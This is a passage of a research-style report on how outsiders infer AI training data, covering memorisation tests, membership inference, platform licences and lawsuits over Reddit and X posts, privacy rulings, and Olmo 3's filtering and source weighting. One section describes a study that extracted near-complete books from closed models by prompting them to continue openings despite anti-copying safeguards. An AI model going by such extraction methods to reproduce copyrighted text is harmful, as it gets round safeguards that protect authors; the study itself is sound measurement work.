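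By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole. A low average can therefore hide books that a model has memorised almost entirely. A developer may also have used a book that its model cannot recite. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, whose name is on the case against Meta, yet none of the models could reproduce more than 0.4% of the novel.

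Two checks suggest that the method rarely gives false alarms. The first used books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. In one of these novels, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the passage Llama 3.1 was most likely to generate had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion. The second check used Phi-4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. In one book of essays, Phi-4 could continue only famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

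Phi-4 had probably learned those lines from other websites. The main weakness of the method is that a match shows that the passage was in the corpus but not where the developer got it. Likewise, a joke that millions of people shared on X will also appear in news articles and on other forums, so a model that can recite it may never have been trained on data from X.

Even so, the method can fill gaps in what developers disclose. The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 have not said whether they used Books3. Cooper and colleagues found that these models could continue distinctive passages from books in that dataset, and conclude that the developers trained them on at least parts of those books, from Books3 or elsewhere.

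Closed models are harder to test, because their developers add safeguards against copying and usually hide the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to carry on, and compared its output with the original. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

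| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so their figures cannot be used to rank the models. They also chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, and even then most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, producing more than 94% of three other books: *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, so its low score reflects its safeguards and is weak evidence of how much it had memorised.

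None of the four models could continue a novel published in July 2025, which was expected because their training data ended earlier. But none could continue *The Duchess War* either, although it was published in 2012 and is in Books3. When a closed model fails the test, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it was never trained on the book, was trained on it but did not memorise it, or is refusing to repeat it.

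### Membership inference

Models will not recite most of the text they were trained on, so membership inference relies on subtler evidence. Training reduces a model's loss on the text it sees, so a text from the corpus should be slightly easier for the model to predict than a similar text from outside it. The investigator checks whether the model's loss on the text in question is unusually low compared with its loss on similar texts that the developer did not use.

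The difficulty lies in finding texts that are similar enough. A set of assembly instructions is easier to predict than a poem, whether or not the model has seen either. Stronger tests therefore add a reference model, ideally one with the same training except for the text in question. The score for a text d is then the difference between two losses:

score(d) = L_reference(d) − L_target(d)

A text that both models predict well scores about zero, and one that only the target model predicts well scores high. Researchers summarise how well such scores work with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member (a text from the training data) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

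Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether they could detect that a text was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on samples of web text. Even with 128 reference models for each test, far more than most investigators could afford to train, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. For the 1-billion-parameter model it was 0.553, little better than guessing. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. They found no correlation between how easily the test detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model, so a text that the test misses may still be extractable.

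Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many of them took their members from before a model's cutoff date and their non-members from after it. Texts from different years mention different people, products and events, so a test can separate the two groups by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them. On several of these benchmarks, simple classifiers that did not use the model at all did better than the published tests. Comparing a forum's posts from 2023 with its posts from 2026 has the same problem. A fair test would compare posts the developer used with unused posts from the same forum and the same months, but outsiders rarely know which posts were unused.

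Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the flaw by controlling the training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reference was the institute's own version, trained on the same data without those additions, which is a closer match than any real investigator would have.

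Training a model once on a document that was not already in its training data raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. A membership test that used a reference model to detect this increase had an AUC of 0.767. But when Banaei and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, the test identified only 3.8% of members. Tests without a reference model had AUCs between about 0.52 and 0.57.

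Several conditions made detection easier:

- Repetition: the test caught about 79% of research papers that the model saw eight times, against 6% of those it saw once, although these figures come from small samples.
- Short, formulaic text: with a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of research papers.
- Collections: 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had seen the collection. With only an earlier published version of the model as the reference, it took 87 pairs.
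- Fine-tuning: tests work much better on text from fine-tuning than from pre-training, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025).

The second and third of these are encouraging for tests of platform posts, which are short and numerous. A company with millions of posts has a far better chance of proving that a developer trained on them than someone with a single post. It would still need comparable posts that it knew the developer had not used.

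Training OLMo 2 on some research papers also made it better at predicting papers it had never seen. The gain on unseen papers, 0.042 per token, was larger than the extra gain from having trained on a particular paper, 0.023. Someone running a careless test could therefore accuse a developer of using one forum's posts when it had used only similar posts from elsewhere, and adding more posts to the test would not correct the mistake.

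An investigator also could not expect results this good with a frontier model. The test requires the probability of every token, which Ahmed and colleagues could not get from the four closed models they studied. An outsider could not train a near-copy of a frontier model to use as a reference, either.

### What a positive result is worth

Even a sound test can mislead people about a single text, because the chance that a flagged text was in the training data depends on what share of the tested texts were. Suppose an investigator runs a test on 1,000 posts, and it flags 5% of those that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't, which is slightly better than the basic result on OLMo 2.

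If the developer used half of them, the test flags 25 of the 500 members and 5 of the 500 non-members. Of the 30 flagged posts, 25 were in the training data, so a flag means an 83% chance of membership. If the developer used only a tenth, the test flags 5 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members. A flag then means a chance of 5 in 14, or about 36%. With m as the share of the posts that the developer used, the general formula is:

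P(member | flag) = 0.05m / (0.05m + 0.01(1 − m))

The test is equally accurate in both cases. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by five, so the odds after a flag depend heavily on the odds before it, which the investigator usually has to estimate. If court records show that a developer downloaded a whole archive, m, the share of texts that were in the training data, may be high for that archive. Without such evidence, m could be close to zero. When m is 0.2%, Banaei and colleagues calculate that more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged by their test would be false alarms.

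If a developer used none of a person's 1,000 posts, the test would still flag about ten of them, and publishing only those ten would look like proof that the developer had used them. The lack of a flag is almost uninformative, because if the developer used half the posts, an unflagged post still has a 49% chance of being in the training data.

### The missing source mix

Investigators can sometimes establish that a developer held a particular collection, or that a model was trained on certain passages. To explain the model's behaviour, they would also need to know what share of its training came from each source after filtering and repetition. No outside method recovers these shares. Counting the passages a model can reproduce would overweight famous books and much-copied posts, and underweight the ordinary text that makes up most of a corpus.

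Membership scores don't measure it either. In the OLMo 2 experiment, edited Wikipedia pages supplied more of the added tokens than new Wikipedia pages, but the model's predictions improved less on unseen edited pages than on unseen new ones. The scores were also a poor guide to when the model was trained on a text. Documents from early in the run and from near the end left traces of about the same strength, because the early ones had a larger effect at first but that effect had longer to fade. Other parts of training are even harder to test, because outsiders don't have the text of the pages that a filter removed or the rules that a developer used to grade answers.

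Developers keep records of their training data mixes. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the company gave the other side a spreadsheet showing what went into the mixes behind various models, then demanded it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over the spreadsheet when Alsup ruled that June. He criticised the company for resisting efforts to put on record which books it had used for training.

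## Who holds social-media data and on what terms it is used

Terms of service, court orders and privacy rulings are public, so outsiders can often find out who holds posts from X or Reddit and who has permission to train on them. This helps narrow down which models a platform could have shaped, although companies that never had permission also obtain posts. Outsiders cannot measure how much of a model's training came from either platform.

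Three kinds of data are easily confused: public posts, private messages, and users' conversations with a company's AI assistant. A company may train on one kind and not another. In Europe, Meta said it would use public posts and conversations with its assistant but not private messages, according to Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025).

Companies can also use private data without training models on it. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* describes a change that let Google's Gemini Deep Research tool read users' Gmail, Drive and Chat accounts. This kind of retrieval does not by itself add anyone's email to a training corpus. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise adverts and content outside the EU, the UK and South Korea.

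For public posts, the position on the main Western platforms is as follows:

| Platform | Who may train on public posts | Known start | Can users refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | xAI | By mid-2024 | Yes, in the privacy settings |
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta | 27 May 2025 in the EU; no single date elsewhere | Yes in the EU, with an objection form |
| Reddit | Google and OpenAI, under licence | 2024 | No opt-out, but users can delete posts |
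| YouTube | Google | No date published | Not for Google's own training |
| LinkedIn | LinkedIn | November 2025 in the EU and UK; earlier in the US | Yes, in the settings |

### X and xAI

xAI bought X in March 2025, so the network and the developer of Grok belong to the same group. In its EU summary, xAI lists audio from X videos among its sources, and says it does not train on X data from users who have opted out.

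X allows training on users' posts by default, so users have to find the opt-out setting themselves. X told Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, that it introduced the setting on 16 July 2024, according to the FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025). The commissioner found the setting sufficient under Swiss law. Opting out keeps a user's posts out of later training but cannot remove what Grok has already learned from them.

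X is much stricter with outsiders. In June 2025 it changed its developer agreement to forbid using X content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI assistants. Its 2026 terms of service also keep earlier limits on automated access and data collection, with a schedule of set damages, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The November 2024 version set the damages at $15,000 for every million posts someone accessed in a day without permission. At that rate, 100 million posts would cost $1.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, so the threat of a lawsuit is probably a greater deterrent.

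### Meta, YouTube and LinkedIn

In its public statement on training data, Meta says public Facebook and Instagram posts help its models be "contextually aware" and behave as people expect. It gives no single start date because it adds data continually.

A European user's objection covers only part of the information Meta holds about them, so someone who opts out may still appear in the training data. Meta told users it could still process information about them if they appeared in someone else's public image or if another person mentioned them.

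Google confirmed in 2025 that it trains AI models on some YouTube videos. Uploaders cannot refuse this. Since December 2024 they have also been able to let outside companies train on their videos, but this setting is off by default. Google therefore has a considerable advantage over competitors that respect the setting.

Microsoft's LinkedIn trains AI models on profiles and public posts. Open Terms Archive reports that LinkedIn extended this practice to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong after already applying it everywhere else. Users in these five places have to opt out manually. LinkedIn posts differ from those on an ordinary forum because people write them under their own names and often with an employer in mind.

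### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance owns the Chinese video network Douyin and, outside the United States, TikTok. Tencent owns WeChat and QQ. Both companies build frontier models and have published EU summaries. The AI Accountability Lab gave ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Tencent's Hy3 a C+ and a C. The lab gave the leading American models similar grades.

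Ownership alone is weak evidence that either company trains its models on its users' posts. Much of what people write on WeChat is private messages, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to have consent or another legal ground before training on personal information. Releasing a model's weights does not show whether it was trained on users' posts either. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, could not identify any sources of training data for ByteDance's open-weight Seed-OSS.

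TikTok's €530 million fine in Ireland was for transfers of personal data, not AI training. The regulator has been reconsidering the accompanying ban on transfers since a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

### Reddit's licences

Reddit has no frontier model and sells access to its posts instead. It announced a licence with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI that May. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* puts Google's payments at roughly $60 million a year. Together, the two licences are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

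Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Reddit was debating whether to renew the Google deal. Reddit complains that Google's AI-written search results answer people's questions without sending them to Reddit. The company announced its financial results on 30 July without a new licence, and its shares fell 21% the next day. Chief executive Steve Huffman called data licensing "an expanding marketplace" that extended beyond Google and OpenAI, but would not comment on the status of new agreements.

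Reddit's finances help explain why it might give up the licensing money. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from everything else, including data licences (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). At that rate, losing 2% of its advertising revenue over a year would cost Reddit more than Google's annual fee. Search traffic fell during the quarter, and Reddit warned that if the decline continued, its daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage by the end of the year.

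The Straits Times reports that Reddit's executives want chatbots to show when an answer comes from Reddit and to direct people to the site, so any new contract is likely to cover more than training. Those requests concern posts that a chatbot retrieves, because it can cite their source. A company with a licence may be paying for posts to retrieve, so the licence does not prove that a particular model was trained on Reddit.

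### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in 2025, alleging that the company's bots had scraped posts to train Claude. The suit does not claim copyright infringement, and Reddit's users generally own the copyright in what they write. Instead, Reddit makes five claims under state law:

- Breach of contract: Anthropic broke the terms of Reddit's user agreement.
- Unjust enrichment: it profited unfairly from the posts.
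- Trespass to chattels: its bots interfered with Reddit's servers.
- Interference with contract: it disrupted Reddit's agreements with its users, including promises about their privacy.
- Unfair competition: it broke California's law on business practices.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that federal copyright law overrode Reddit's state claims because they were really about copying. Federal law overrides a state claim if the claim covers the kind of work that copyright protects and asserts a right equivalent to copyright. Judge Trina Thompson accepted that Reddit's content was probably the right kind of work, but she found that all five claims involved something more than copying, such as how Anthropic got access or what it had told Reddit. She sent the case back to state court in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal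 court*).

The judge's order covers only which court will hear Reddit's case against Anthropic. She found that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she relied on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic has not yet answered on the merits. Anthropic's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the agreement allows bots onto the site but not scraping. The ruling makes the case harder for Anthropic because fair use, which helped AI companies in the book cases, is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract.

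Other judges may see such claims differently. In May 2024 Judge Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's use of books, dismissed a suit by X against Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells public web data. He held that X could not use state law to give itself copyright-like control over its users' posts. Reddit has tried to avoid that result by stressing its duties to users, such as respecting their decisions to delete posts, and the load on its servers. The main legal question for any platform that wants to control posts it does not own is whether those points amount to more than an objection to copying.

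Reddit's other suit, filed in October 2025, accuses SerpApi, a company that sells search data, of scraping Reddit posts from Google's search results, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of buying them. On 31 July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether they are true.

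Law360 describes the Reddit posts as material for training Perplexity's models, but Perplexity's main product searches the web before it answers, so posts could also appear in its answers through retrieval. Evidence from the case may show which happened. Critics of the suit include Techdirt, which published *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). They have reason to worry about the suit's reach, because if a platform can control posts that a search engine already displays, researchers and archivists who collect public pages may face similar claims.

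### Consent or legitimate interest

European privacy law gives users more say than American law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, even if the data is public. One basis is consent, which requires people to agree first. Another is legitimate interest, which lets the company go ahead if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for it, and does not override people's interests and rights. Users can then object. Because most people never change a default setting, requiring consent would probably leave a company with a small fraction of its users' posts.

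In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU, took the company to court over its use of EU users' public posts to train Grok. X suspended the practice that August and made its commitment permanent the next month, which ended the case. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* describes this as a permanent end to training on those posts.

The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, a period that began more than two months before the opt-out date X gave the Swiss commissioner. It did not stop X from training on other European posts. In March 2025 the commissioner noted that X also offered its opt-out in the EU, which would have been pointless if X had stopped using Europeans' posts altogether.

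The Irish regulator returned to the matter in April 2025, when it opened an inquiry into whether X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok was lawful and transparent. The inquiry covers only the posts that X's Irish company controlled (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

Meta took longer to start training on users' posts. In 2024 it told the Irish regulator that it planned to use adults' public posts, then paused when the regulator raised problems. It revised the plan after the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion on AI training. Law Society Gazette's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) says the changes included clearer notices and easier objection forms. The regulator asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its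 safeguards were working.

Privacy groups also objected to the revised plan. The Austrian group noyb argued that Meta should ask for consent, and threatened legal action. It warned that once a model has been trained on someone's posts, the company may be unable to honour a later request to erase them. People without a Facebook account may still appear in other people's posts, and they are unlikely to see a notice about objecting.

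A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that intruded less on users. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. Because the proceeding was urgent, the court assessed the law only provisionally, and another court could still reach a different conclusion after a full trial.

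The Cologne court also considered the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Article 5(2) restricts how the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", combine personal data from different services without consent. The court found no breach, because Meta was not linking data about the same person across its services. An essay in Network Law Review warns that Article 5(2) could divide AI development in Europe according to whether a company is a gatekeeper, regardless of the type of data or the risk of harm. Meta, Google, Microsoft and ByteDance are gatekeepers, but the European Commission decided in 2024 not to designate X as one. The rule could therefore restrict Meta's use of data from its own networks more than xAI's use of data from X.

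For investigators, the dates matter more than the legal theories. A Meta model whose training data ended before 27 May 2025 was probably trained on few European posts supplied by Meta itself, although it may also have been trained on some from web crawls. The opt-outs and the 2024 undertaking changed which posts xAI could use to train Grok, but xAI has not published how many posts this excluded.

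### Private messages and AI agents

Companies often distinguish sharply between public posts and private messages, but that distinction has become harder to maintain because AI agents can read and act on a user's accounts. A person who connects an agent to an inbox also exposes the messages of everyone who has written to it. Those people probably do not know about the agent and have had no chance to opt out.

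Ireland's Data Protection Commission revealed on 4 December 2026 that several companies had planned to train models on data their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*). The companies, which it did not name, have now promised not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR.

X had already trained AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to a POLITICO report cited in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. X confirmed in November 2026 that it had suspended this at the Irish regulator's request. Gerke also covers the suspension in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. EconoTimes does not say whether the information came from private messages, or what X did about the models it had already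 trained.

### How exclusive the data is

Older posts are widely available. The Pushshift project copied most of Reddit through the site's own data feed and shared the results, until Reddit restricted its access in 2023. One release, covering 2005 to 2019, contained about 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments. The Allen Institute for AI included Reddit text from Pushshift in the corpus for its first OLMo models. Any developer that downloaded such an archive could train on it without a licence from Reddit, though possibly at legal risk. Old web crawls, news articles and screenshots also contain posts from Reddit and X.

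Newer posts are harder to collect. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and Reddit is moving towards requiring people to log in. Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*, reports that Reddit plans to test this first in some markets outside the United States, and that nearly 59% of its daily users were logged out in the third quarter of 2026. One aim is to stop AI companies from scraping posts, according to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that the homepage will stay open to everyone. A login requirement would make scraping slower and easier to detect. It could also strengthen Reddit's contract claims, because people who create accounts must accept its terms.

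Even then, Reddit's recent posts would not be exclusive to one developer. Google and OpenAI have licences, Reddit wants more customers, and it alleges in lawsuits that other companies took posts without paying. X and Meta can keep more of their data to themselves because they own both the networks and the models. They may also hold records that a scraper cannot copy, such as deleted posts and data on which posts people lingered over, hid or reported. xAI mentions "associated metadata" in its EU summary but does not specify what it includes.

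xAI and Meta therefore have a substantial advantage in recent, complete data from their own networks, but a much smaller one in older posts. This limits what a model's style can reveal about its sources. A model that argues like a Reddit thread may have learned to do so from a licensed feed, a Pushshift file or another forum altogether. Better evidence would be a model that, with search turned off, knows details from many recent posts that appeared on only one platform.

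## Filtering, rewriting and weighting the sources

Developers discard most of the raw text they collect, so a company with a huge archive of posts can still train its model on very little of it. Developers also use AI models to rewrite some of the remaining text, and they repeat the parts they value most. These choices determine the source mix, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. The process can be studied in open-data models such as Olmo 3, a well-documented case that the Allen Institute for AI pre-trained on a corpus named Dolma 3.

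### From web pages to clean text

About three-quarters of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 of its snapshots, which run to the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. Common Crawl collects web pages as code, which mixes the article or forum thread with menus, adverts and layout instructions. An extraction program removes the code and keeps the readable text.

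Simple rules then remove known spam and adult sites, documents that are too short or too long, and text with too many symbols, too few letters, stock spam phrases or a lot of repetition. A small classifier detects the language, and Ettinger and colleagues kept only documents with English text. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents. If Olmo 3 writes poor Portuguese, the language filter is a more likely cause than a shortage of Portuguese on the web.

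Filtering rules designed for web pages can remove a lot of social media content, because many posts are short and full of symbols. A company that trains on its own network's posts could use looser rules, or join all the replies in a thread into one long document, so outsiders can't estimate how many posts it keeps by applying someone else's rules.

Removing duplicates cut the remaining documents by another three-quarters. Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the collection. They then looked for near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, and kept the most recent version. Finally, they deleted surplus copies of repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 500 characters of English). This removed 14% of the text but few whole documents.

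| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After the rules and language detection | 38.8 billion |
| After deleting exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After deleting near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After deleting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pre-training mix | 3.15 billion |

At most one in 80 of the original documents reached the model.

Deduplication also changes which posts can influence a model. If ten thousand accounts pasted the same sentence recommending pickle juice for kettles, a pipeline like this one would keep one copy, but it would keep most of the posts if people had given the tip in their own words.

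Other developers follow similar steps, though not always in the same order. *OLMo* (2024), on the Allen Institute's first open model, describes filtering for quality before removing duplicates. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), on another family of models, describes applying rules and classifiers, then removing duplicates, then weighting the data. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates before they scored the text for quality. Deleting the copies discarded a clue to quality, because pages that many sites copy tend to be better than average, but it let them choose which documents the model would see more than once.

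### Scoring quality

A quality classifier is a small program that learns from examples of good and ordinary text, then scores every document. The scores depend heavily on the choice of examples. For Dolma 3, the good examples came from four datasets. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat consist largely of AI-written instructions, questions and replies. The ordinary examples were a sample of web text.

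A page therefore scores well if its wording resembles a helpful answer, but the classifier cannot check whether the answer is true. It would probably score a forum thread with a patient explanation above an exchange of insults containing the same facts, so the filter changes the tone of the corpus as well as its content. Reddit also influenced Dolma 3 by helping to define what counted as good writing on every other site, which a list of sources would not show.

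Ettinger and colleagues used a second classifier to sort the web text into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. They then divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score, which gave 480 groups that they could include, exclude or repeat separately.

Developers usually set a quality-score threshold and keep one copy of everything above it. To get 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, a developer would keep the top quarter. Ettinger and colleagues got better results by repeating the best text and taking less of the rest. A developer could reach the same total with three copies of the best 50 billion tokens and one copy of the next 100 billion. One of their examples drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times. They set seven as the maximum after testing, because each extra copy adds less than the one before.

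### Privacy and safety filters

Personal information is hard to filter by rule, since the same details, such as a person's name and employer, can be harmless in a conference paper and private in a bank statement. For their collection of academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues therefore considered whether each type of document was meant for the public. One AI model flagged sensitive details on the first page, and a smaller one identified the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. Rules based on both results removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

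The privacy filter accounted for a small part of the total reduction. The crawler found 238 million PDFs. Language checks and text extraction reduced these to 160 million, deduplication to 156 million, and the privacy filter to 148 million. Further rules, such as removing documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, left 108 million.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes the Allen Institute's earlier corpus, also lists a filter for toxic text. Such filters can remove useful knowledge too.

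Cleaning can also remove evidence of where a text came from. Meta ran a script on its pirated books that deleted lines containing terms such as "ISBN", "Copyright" and "All rights reserved" from the first and last quarters of each book. *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by authors suing Meta, calls this an attempt to hide the copying. Meta replied that the lines were repetitive boilerplate and that removing them improved the data. Developers routinely delete boilerplate, so the script alone doesn't prove that Meta meant to hide anything. Either way, a model trained on the cleaned books is less likely to print a copyright notice that would reveal its source.

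### Rewriting by other models

Developers rewrite some text before training a model on it. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues paired posts from Reddit forums on academic subjects with comments on those posts, then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn each pair into multiple-choice questions with answers. The resulting dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards, contains 21.6 billion tokens, and the midtraining mix includes 5.9 billion of them.

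Rewriting Reddit posts as flashcards keeps facts but removes most of the discussion's social character. Jokes, sarcasm and the way people on Reddit disagree are unlikely to survive in a multiple-choice question. A model could therefore learn facts from a platform without sounding like its users. A developer could also report the flashcards as synthetic data in an EU summary, which would give readers no reason to suspect that they began as Reddit posts.

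Ettinger and colleagues tested the flashcards in a short training run on 10 billion tokens, half of them flashcards and half web text. The resulting model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than one trained on web text alone, and more than 2 points higher on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics. These gains probably overstate the effect on the finished model, because flashcards made up half of the trial but only 5.9% of the midtraining mix. The flashcards are also in the same multiple-choice format as the tests, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that format. Ettinger and colleagues kept such material out of pre-training partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores and can obscure the effects of other sources.

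Developers also rewrite text for legal reasons. A set of mathematical web pages rewritten by Meta's Llama models did well in trials, but its licence had restrictions. Ettinger and colleagues therefore made their own version by giving the same instructions to a different model, Qwen3. In a short trial, the Qwen3 version raised scores on a competition mathematics test by 18.5 points, compared with 16 for the Llama version.

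Rewriting doesn't always help. Ettinger and colleagues tested the AI-written parts of another dataset, Nemotron-CC, and found that only the question-and-answer pairs were worth including. The other four kinds of text, including condensed versions of pages and lists of facts, gave worse results than natural text.

### The weighted loss

After cleaning, the developer decides how much of each source to use. During training, the model's loss is then a weighted sum of its losses on the separate sources:

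L = Σ wᵢLᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

Lᵢ is the average loss per token on source i, and wᵢ is that source's share of the training tokens. If nᵢ is the number of tokens that the source has left after filtering, and rᵢ is the number of times the developer uses them, then:

wᵢ = rᵢnᵢ / Σ rⱼnⱼ, with the sum running over all sources

Using a source twice instead of once doubles the numerator of this fraction. If the total length of training is fixed, the source's weight doubles and the other weights shrink. But the model learns less from the second reading than from the first, because the text is no longer new, and the repetition makes memorisation more likely.

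The weights matter most when a change that improves the model on one source makes it worse on others. Suppose a change would lower the model's loss on social-media posts by 0.5 and raise its loss on everything else by 0.01. It would raise the total loss by about 0.003 if posts had a weight of 1.3%, but lower it by about 0.016 if they had a weight of 5%. Training therefore encourages the change only if posts make up more than about 2% of the mix. Many changes involve no such trade-off, because a large model can learn to write one way in a forum thread and another way in an encyclopedia.

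These are the sources of Dolma 3's pre-training mix, with the size of each before and after weighting:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
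| Papers with mathematical markup | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Without weighting, code would have made up 1.5% of the corpus and mathematical web pages 0.4%. Ettinger and colleagues used some web pages up to seven times and left many out, so individual pages differed widely from the average for web pages.

The table has no separate row for social media. The institute's first OLMo corpus included Reddit as a separate source, but in Dolma 3's pre-training mix any forum threads are among the web pages. The flashcards make up 5.9% of midtraining but only about 0.1% of all the tokens in the first two stages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately left small sources like the flashcards out of pre-training, where trillions of other tokens would swamp them, and saved them for the much shorter midtraining.

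Less is known about the mixes behind closed models, but lawsuits have revealed some details. According to Judge Chhabria's ruling for Meta in the authors' case, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), about two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl. The rest came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, the code-sharing site GitHub, Stack Exchange and two collections of books. Meta had stopped publishing a full list of its sources after Llama 1. The plaintiffs' brief also quotes a 2024 strategy document in which Meta aimed to license roughly 10 to 20% of the text for Llama 4, but this target doesn't show what Meta finally used.

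### From 5 trillion tokens to 1.3%

An invented example shows how far a source can shrink. Suppose a company holds 5 trillion raw tokens of posts from its own network. Cleaning and deduplication leave a fifth of them, or 1 trillion. The quality filter keeps a tenth of those, or 0.1 trillion. The company uses these posts twice, so they supply 0.2 trillion tokens, which is 1.3% of a training run of 15 trillion:

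5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 / 15 ≈ 0.013

Because the steps multiply, a change to any one of them changes the result in proportion. Each row below changes one step and leaves the others as they were:

| Change | Tokens of posts in training | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 trillion | 1.3% |
| Cleaning leaves two-fifths | 0.4 trillion | 2.7% |
| The quality filter keeps half | 1 trillion | 6.7% |
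| The company uses the posts once | 0.1 trillion | 0.7% |
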